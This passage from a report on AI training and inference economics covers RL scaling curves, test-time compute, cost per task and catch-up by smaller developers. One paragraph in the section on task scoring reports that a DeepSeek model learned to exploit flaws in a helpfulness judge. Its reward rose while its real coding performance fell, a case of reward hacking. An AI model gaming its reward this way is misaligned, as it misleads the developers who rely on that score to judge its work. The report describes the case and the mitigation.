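
R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the team's largest run, B was 1.70, which gives these values:

| Compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of the possible gain |
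|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 2% |
| 0.5 times | 24% |
| 1 times | 50% |
| 2 times | 76% |
| 5 times | 94% |
| 10 times | 98% |

A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes the model from almost none of the possible gain to almost all of it, and even a thousandfold increase after that adds hardly anything. In pre-training, by contrast, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, according to the scaling law.

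Developers can therefore spend money on raising A, the ceiling, or on reaching it with less compute. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, longer attempts and larger batches of questions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a method that looks better in a short test can do worse in a long training run. Doing the last layer's calculations with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it removed small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected speed.

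The size of the base model mattered too. Llama 4 Scout, a sparse model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. Pre-training and reinforcement learning are partly complements because a better base model solves more problems by chance early on, which gives the training more correct answers to reinforce.

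The team's predictions were accurate. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the full run of 100,000 GPU-hours levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the kind of curve used for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

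These tests extended the curve only two or three times beyond the data, which is enough to decide whether to continue a run but far too little to forecast one a thousand times larger. At $4 to $5 an hour, the 100,000 GPU-hours would have cost $400,000 to $500,000. Adjusted for the faster chips, those hours are about a thousandth of the GPU time Epoch AI estimates for all of Grok 4's training. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) calls the paper the first definitive one on the subject, but notes that open work on large-scale training methods usually lags well behind the leading laboratories.

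### Is there really a ceiling?

Research from 2026 also found that performance rises predictably with compute, but the evidence for a ceiling is less clear. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone and on mathematics with code. The S-curve fitted the results well, but so did a straight line on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Such a line keeps rising until it reaches a perfect score, so these runs can't show whether performance levels off before then.

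*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) ran into a related problem. Its runs were too short to locate the ceiling, so it also used a straight line, which is what a short stretch of an S-curve looks like. The slope of that line depends on where the model is on the curve:

gain per unit of log compute = B × (R − R₀) × (A − R) ÷ (A − R₀)

The curve is steepest halfway up and nearly flat at both ends. Two developers using the same method could therefore measure very different gains from doubling their compute because one had already trained for longer.

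The evidence for a stable ceiling is better in theorem proving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the S-curve to the share of training problems a model had solved so far. Removing up to 30% of the latest data, or a random half of the points, changed the estimated ceiling by only 1.1%. The paper still treats the ceiling as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true value.

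The longest successful extrapolation comes from outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of training runs up to 100 times larger in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. Its predictions were more reliable for Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, than for average game scores. How well this carries over to language models is unknown.

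Researchers also disagree about which choices raise the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review, says that numerical precision and the formula for adjusting the model mostly affect speed. In early experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that both raised the ceiling. But when they combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended up at about the same level, which supports the review. According to the review, better training problems, more reliable scoring and longer attempts are more likely to raise the ceiling. It also warns against treating the equations as a universal law.

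### How much a model learns from each attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, so the scores for all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's answers carried at most 0.7 megabytes. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token. At a loss of 1.93, which the corrected scaling law gives for a budget of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, each token carries about 2.8 bits that the model had not predicted. So 4,000 tokens of ordinary text carry about 11,000 bits, compared with at most one bit for the score on a 4,000-token attempt.

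A pass-or-fail score carries a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a score carries only 0.08 bits on average. For similar reasons, Khatri and colleagues stopped using problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

One reply is that the information in a reward is more useful than the information in ordinary text. Most of what is unpredictable in text is names, facts and choices of wording, while the reward depends on whether the model solved the problem. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold on less than a megabyte of such feedback. This is easier to explain if the base model could already do most of the reasoning steps and mainly had to learn when to use them.

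A developer can also get more training signal from each score by fine-tuning a model on the answers that scored well. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples. Where it had sampled several answers to a prompt, it kept only the correct ones. This gave the model feedback on every token of a successful answer instead of one score for the whole answer.

These replies help explain why early reinforcement learning achieved so much for so little spending, but Ord's argument gets stronger as tasks get longer. An agent that writes a million tokens while working on a software project may still get a single pass or fail at the end. Scoring intermediate steps would help, and Khatri and colleagues suggest studying such rewards next, but that requires building a reliable way to score them.

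### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's releases show how the returns from reinforcement learning can change a developer's plans. GPT-4.5, which had a very large pre-training run, disappointed the company. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5. OpenAI instead put more post-training into a smaller model.

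According to Epoch AI, developers shifted spending toward post-training because it became a less expensive way to improve a model. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, Epoch AI's example, tripling the post-training costs an extra $4 million, while tripling the pre-training costs an extra $400 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods could match the $202 million model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training, for a total of $22 million. It calls this saving a rough figure based on limited data.

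According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training tasks. Larger models take longer to produce attempts, so each experiment costs more, and Anthropic's lead in coding put OpenAI under pressure to release something soon. GPT-5's compute saving applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

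Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that reinforcement learning would not stay cheap relative to pre-training. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of the pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it from there would double the total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

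OpenAI's disclosures about GPT-6 Astra support the forecast. Astra's cluster was larger than the one Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5 and had faster chips, so Astra would have used less compute than GPT-4.5 only if its run was much shorter.

The reasoning behind the forecast is harder to check, because OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no amounts. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman would not say whether Astra had a newly pre-trained base, though he said much of the compute went into safety and alignment. OpenAI also told Axios that Astra was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models. Running those models also takes compute, which a count of Astra's own training FLOP might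 not include.

### The cost of tasks and scoring

The disclosed costs of reinforcement learning cover chips, but a developer also needs tasks and a way to score them. Mathematics problems with known answers are easy to reuse. Software tasks take more work to set up, because the model must be able to run code, change files and see the results. MiniMax built isolated environments for this from real software problems, and automatically generated logic puzzles of 41 kinds.

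Writing and checking tasks by hand could easily cost more than the computing. At a hypothetical $10 each, 53,000 problems would cost $530,000, about as much as MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning run. A task that took an expert a day to build would cost far more. Epoch AI names the supply of training environments as one of the main limits on how fast developers can expand reinforcement learning.

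Extra training can also do harm if the scoring is poor. For questions without a single right answer, DeepSeek trained one model to judge helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another to judge safety on 106,000 labelled examples. When DeepSeek trained a model for too long against the helpfulness judge, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces problems fell, because it had learned to exploit flaws in the judge (reward hacking). DeepSeek therefore used these judges only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

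## When can compute at the time of use replace training?

After training, a user with a reliable way to score answers can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep an attempt that passes. This lets a cheap model match a far more expensive one on some tasks, if the cheap model already has a fair chance of success. The user pays for the extra attempts with every query, so the saving on training shrinks as usage grows.

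Researchers call the compute a model uses to answer a query test-time compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that it improves only the current answer, but that a user can direct it at hard or valuable queries and get quick answers to easy ones.

### The main methods

The simplest method is to have the model write out its reasoning at greater length before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can split a problem into steps, notice a mistake and try another approach. Reinforcement learning trains models to do this well. Every extra token adds to the cost of the answer, and many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason.

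A user can also ask for many separate attempts. The software picks each token partly at random, so the same question produces different answers. If the answer is a program, the software can run every attempt against a set of tests and keep one that passes. It can do the same for formal proofs with a proof checker. If no such checker exists, the software can take the most common final answer (majority voting) or have another model score the answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

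Search applies the scoring to unfinished solutions. The model might write 16 possible opening steps, and a scoring model trained to judge single steps picks the best four. The first model then continues each in four ways, and the cycle repeats until some solutions are complete. This wastes less compute on hopeless attempts, but an early scoring error can eliminate a correct path.

In a team of agents, one model divides a long task into parts, other copies work on the parts at the same time, and the first model combines the results. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes OpenAI's Astra as a model family built to coordinate several agents over long periods. Agents can check each other's work, but they also have to read it. If ten agents each read everything the other nine write, the team reads nine tokens for every token it writes.

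### How far repeated attempts go

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 63%. With 500 attempts it gives 99%.

Making many attempts helps only if the user can tell which one is right. Majority voting will almost never choose an answer that turns up once in 100 attempts. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, then 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of being right, will produce on average about one right answer and one wrong answer that pass. More attempts produce more of both. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the answers that pass are right.

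When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is close to zero, the number of attempts needed becomes impractical. An even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 at p = 1%, 6,900 at 0.01% and 690,000 at one in a million. If the model lacks a necessary fact or never generates the right approach, p may be exactly zero, and then no number of attempts is enough.

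The formula also overestimates the share of problems solved when it is applied to a set of problems using their average p. One model's attempts share its weaknesses, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems on average because it has a 2% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts per problem would solve 43% of the set, not the 63% that the average implies. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that using the average never gives an underestimate, and gives an overestimate whenever problems differ in difficulty.

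Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on mathematics problems, formal proofs, programming contests and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. Models made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, or 250 for the software faults. The table compares some of their results with what the formula gives for the average p.

| Model and task | Solved with one attempt | Attempts | Formula with average p | Solved at least once |
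|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 15.9% | 5 | 58% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 15.9% | 250 | Nearly 100% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 57% |

The gains continued across the whole range, but each took many more attempts than the last, because the problems still unsolved were those with the smallest p. The Pythia models solved none of the programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained too little code.

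Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model cost about 3.6 cents per fault and solved 29.6% of the faults. One attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 17 cents and solved 26.7%, and one by GPT-4o cost 13 cents and solved 24%. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 56%, more than the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time. But at the same price per attempt, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per fault, more than ten times the cost of one Sonnet attempt. The stronger models had only one attempt per fault, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would have improved with the same $1.80.

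All these results count a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On competition mathematics, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems solved from 82.9% to 98.4% for Llama 3 8B. When voting or a scoring model was used to choose an answer without the answer key, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Software tests can also be unreliable, and for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems they gave inconsistent results on the same code. A programmer fixing a new fault may also have no test for the repair until someone writes one.

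### Trading training against use

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a developer should put extra compute into a larger model or into more work per question. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition mathematics problems. To test both revision and search, they trained one version to revise its own answers and another to score each step of a solution.

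The best method depended on a question's difficulty, measured by how often the base model solved it in 2,048 tries. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best for easy questions, while a mixture of revision and fresh attempts often worked best for harder ones. The usual method is to generate many answers and take the highest-scoring one. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched that method's results with as little as a quarter of the compute.

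They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. A model M times larger multiplies both the training compute (6ND) and the compute for each token in use (2N) by M. For the same total compute, the small model can therefore multiply its compute per question by:

M + 3 × (M − 1) × (pre-training tokens ÷ tokens generated in use)

How much compute the small model can spend on each question depends heavily on usage. If the model generates 0.16 tokens in use for every pre-training token, the small model can spend 258 times its normal compute per question. The multiple falls to 63 at 0.79 tokens and to 16 at 22 tokens. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and when usage was light, while the larger model was usually better for the hardest questions or heavy usage.

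The experiment favoured the small model in some ways. Snell and colleagues did not count the compute for the 2,048 tries used to measure difficulty, and they did not let the larger model search or revise. They also assumed that the larger model trained on no more text than the small one, although under the scaling law training text should grow with model size. The result for hard questions is therefore fairly strong evidence for pre-training, at least with the methods of 2024.

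A developer who expects a model to make many attempts at each question can also plan its training around that. Roberts and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, varying model size, training text and the number of attempts together. They set the compute at the time of use to what a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one pass, which gives a 1-billion-parameter model 70 attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model than under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, trained on far more tokens per parameter. Their tasks were easy enough for tiny models. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, so the advice applies best where checking answers is easy and reliable.

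### What current models cost per task

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reports each model's average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. The July figures below come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the November figure from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Effort settings are in brackets.

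| Model | Date | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | July 2026 | $0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | July 2026 | $0.26 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | July 2026 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | July 2026 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | July 2026 | $1.04 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $2.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $4 |

The last few points of performance were expensive. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored three points below Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol cost slightly more than Kimi K3 and scored one point below Claude Fable 5. The November figure is not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed the tasks in the index between July and November.

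The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's at its launch in September. On coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens, so the two models cost about the same per task, and Astra scored two points higher. It also matched Claude Fable 5 on coding at less than half the cost. On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra only equalled Sol's score and cost more, because its higher token price outweighed the savings from using fewer tokens.

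Better training can also make a smaller model cheaper to use. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, so it probably also used somewhat fewer tokens. The larger GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 and $40, scored about five points higher.

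### Where more spending keeps helping

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six effort settings with two kinds of software connecting the model to the games. From one request to the next, the standard software preserves only notes that the model chooses to keep, while OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

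| Effort setting | Standard: score and total cost | With adapter: score and total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard software, the highest effort gave the best score at the lowest total cost, probably because more careful reasoning led to fewer wasted moves, each of which also uses compute. With the adapter, extra effort hardly changed the score because every setting was already close to 100%. The adapter made a far larger difference than any effort setting, so poor software around a model can waste much of what a user spends on reasoning.

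Gains from extra compute at the time of use normally level off. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the typical curve across models as flattening as reasoning time increases. The mathematics results of Brown and colleagues show how early this can happen on tasks without a reliable checker. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* also concludes that gains depend on the task and on the method of search or checking.

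Formal mathematics is a good test of whether more spending keeps helping, because the proof checker Lean can verify proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem. Only GPT-6 Astra solved any. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it settled one problem for $218 in 15 hours and another for $247 in 16 hours. Further attempts brought its total to five but raised the overall cost from about $20,000 for the main run to more than $220,000, so it took roughly eleven times the spending to get two and a half times as many solutions.

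The same results show that the cost of a solution can understate the cost of finding it. The two solutions in the main run cost $465 together, but the whole run cost about 43 times as much, because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find ten research results at roughly $2,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI also tried other major problems without success and has not disclosed how many or what they cost. The $2,000 therefore covers the successful work but leaves out the failed attempts, which a research programme would also have to pay for to get ten such results.

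### A break-even example

Suppose a developer can train a model for $5 million, but it needs $1.00 of computing per query to match a model that cost $500 million to train and needs only $0.05. These figures are hypothetical. After q queries, the total costs are:

small model: $5 million + $1.00 × q

large model: $500 million + $0.05 × q

The large model costs $495 million more to train and saves $0.95 per query, so the two models' total costs are equal after about 521 million queries ($495 million ÷ $0.95).

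| Queries | Small model, total | Large model, total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $15 million | $501 million |
| 100 million | $105 million | $505 million |
| 521 million | $526 million | $526 million |
| 1 billion | $1.0 billion | $550 million |
| 10 billion | $10.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

A service with a million queries a day would take about 17 months to reach the break-even point, and its developer might replace the model before then. At 100 million queries a day, it would take just over five days. The example counts only the cost of the final training runs. If research made each model cost ten times as much to develop, in line with OpenAI's spending in 2024, the break-even point would rise to 5.2 billion queries.

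The break-even point also depends on the mix of queries. Suppose only one query in 20 needs the full $1.00, and the small model can answer the rest for one cent each. Its average cost per query falls to about six cents, and the large model becomes cheaper only after 52 billion queries. The software would also need some compute to recognise the hard queries.

Harder queries, by contrast, favor the large model. With a perfect checker that costs nothing, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. A small model that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time costs $1.00 per success, as in the example. If p is 0.01%, a success costs $100, and the large model pays for itself after 5 million queries. If p is one in a million, a success costs $10,000, and the large model pays for itself after about 50,000 queries. If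 p is zero, the small model fails no matter how many attempts it makes.

A task may require a level of performance that no model on sale can reach. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% at maximum effort, according to R&D World. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

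A small model can be too slow to use even when it is cheaper. If its tokens cost a tenth as much as a large model's, spending $1.00 on the small model buys 200 times as many tokens as spending $0.05 on the large one. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so with enough chips they don't make the user wait longer, but a single line of reasoning has to run in order. If the large model takes 20 seconds, a line of reasoning 200 times as long would take more than an hour at the same speed. Stronger models can save time as well as money. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

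### Who gains more from test-time compute?

Whether repeated attempts help a weak or a strong model more depends on how hard the task is for each. On an easier task, a weak model might succeed 1% of the time and a strong one 50%. With a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 63% for the weak model and almost 100% for the strong one, so the weak model gains more. On a harder task, the models might succeed 0.01% and 1% of the time. A hundred attempts then raise the weak model's chance to only 1% and the strong model's to 63%.

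Brown and colleagues found that, for the same compute, Llama 3 8B solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on two sets of mathematics problems and on formal proofs, but the larger model was nearly always the better choice on programming contests. On the Erdős problems, a more recent example of a hard task, all five systems had $300 per problem and the same perfect checker, and four solved nothing.

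Small teams can still do very well on a narrow task. The ARC Prize contest tightly limits the compute that entries can use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top score in 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, was 24% at $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score rose to 91.25% a year later, with systems that run offline and adapt to each puzzle as they solve it. These systems specialise in visual puzzles, so they are weak evidence about what a small developer could do across many kinds of work.

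A richer developer can also buy more test-time compute for its stronger model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. It also estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. These figures imply that each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Poorer developers can benefit from this gain by renting newer chips, but they still must pay for every attempt.

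## How close can a developer with a small budget get?

The best open-weight models of 2026, most of them Chinese, have matched closed models that came out about four to eight months earlier. Their developers have small budgets only by comparison with the leaders. A final training run may cost them $5 million to $16 million, but MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million a year on research compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as those two companies combined, according to Epoch AI.

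In the same April 2026 article, Epoch AI considered three ways to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute: inventing more efficient methods, copying methods that others have found, and training on the outputs of stronger models. For each, it asked whether the smaller developer gains more than the larger one, since the gap stays tenfold if both make the same saving. That is the right question for a developer trying to match the best current model. A developer that only wants to match an older model also benefits from savings that everyone shares, because they lower the cost of reaching that model's performance.

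### The cost of matching an older model

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year and cites a 2024 study, so its estimate is probably based on the same evidence.

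Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues, using their combined benchmark scale, put the yearly saving at four- to eightfold, depending on which Llama family they used to measure the effect of compute. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, finds savings of 2.5- to 3.5-fold on general tests but more than tenfold in mathematics and coding. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests the highest figure.

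The table shows how much the rate matters, starting with a model that cost $500 million to train and assuming the price of computing stays the same.

| Yearly saving in compute | Cost to match after one year | After two years | Time until $5 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | $185 million | $69 million | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | $83 million | $14 million | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | $8 million | $0.1 million | 1.1 years |

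Much of the disagreement comes from which models each analyst includes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They looked for the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, after correcting for guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP, that is a fall from about $210,000 to $4,200. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. A model first passed the 15% mark in January 2023. If the fall took place over the following 26 months, it averaged roughly 6-fold a year among major developers and 60-fold a year with small developers included.

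The faster rate therefore fairly describes how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach an old score falls, but it may make the models involved look better than they are. A small model can be trained on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation) whose own training compute isn't counted, or its developer can train it to do well on a particular test. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate in this part of their work.

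Users also benefit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and that more efficient methods account for about threefold of this. The same trend weakens the legal thresholds described earlier. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if smaller runs can produce dangerous capabilities, a threshold set in FLOP must be lowered to catch them.

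### Do the savings depend on scale?

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at any budget, because they had too little data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by measuring each method's compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f, which they allowed to change with C.

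Researchers tried to reproduce a 2024 study's estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing innovations from small models one at a time. Most of the innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects, because some of the improvements overlap. Even with estimates from other research for sparse models, better data and better tokenizers, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

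The team found much of the missing gain when it compared designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their reference budget for 2023. At that budget, the change of design reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of training text by 3.7, and all the other changes by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 3,360, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

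One study concludes that new methods have helped large developers more than small ones. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain from these methods may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years. The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest models had 29 million parameters, and it included no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress may come from better data.

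This finding matters more to a university group than to DeepSeek. V3's pre-training used about 250 times the 2023 reference budget, so DeepSeek already works at a scale where the Transformer's advantage is very large. The advantage over LSTMs doesn't widen the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI, because both use Transformers. The gap would widen only if some newer method saved proportionally more compute at 10^27 FLOP than at 10^24. Sparse models may do this. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving from sparsity, but Tian and colleagues measured a larger saving that grew with the budget.

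The yearly rates of efficiency improvement also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers discovered nothing new and only trained larger Transformers each year, efficiency measured against LSTMs would still appear to rise by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. A developer with a fixed budget would see none of that improvement.

### Inventing and copying methods

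Developers who are short of compute have a reason to look for savings. DeepSeek had few chips when it developed its memory-saving attention and its method of comparing answers within a group. Epoch AI adds that a small developer may take more risks, because a failed experiment at the frontier wastes much more compute.

Epoch AI still expects the larger companies to develop new methods faster, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is its weakest argument, because it concedes that some of those ideas may not have needed much compute to find.

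Mertens and colleagues' data partly support both sides. After allowing for compute and release date, they estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A well-made model can therefore beat one with ten times the compute, at least on MMLU-Pro. There is some sign that companies that train smaller models use compute more efficiently, but the pattern was not statistically significant. Some of a company's efficiency advantage may also come from teacher models, which Mertens and colleagues count as part of its technology.

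There is clearer evidence that developers with less compute can copy an advance once someone else has made it. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, several companies released their own within months. One was DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI estimates took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for o1, which is speculative, is ten times as much. In biology, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a rival to Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, within seven months and with only limited public information. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

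Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, but that figure is doubtful. It matches 64 V100 chips running for four weeks at 30% utilisation only if each chip's peak speed is about 31 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI used 125 trillion for the same chip in its ImageGPT estimate, and at that speed RoseTTAFold used nearly twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2. The case is better evidence that copying saves research time than that it saves training compute.

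Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap, partly because large companies copy too. DeepSeek publishes its methods, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of theirs secret. A follower also needs time to work out what the leader did and then, say, three months to train a new model. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hadn't removed the need for experiments, though this doesn't show how much it saved. Both companies built competitive models on a small fraction of Anthropic's research budget, which would have been much harder if they'd had to discover reasoning models for themselves.

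### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer can train its own model on answers written by a stronger one. The industry calls this distillation. In the original, stricter sense, the smaller model (the student) also learns from the probabilities that the larger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. Outside customers usually can't see those probabilities.

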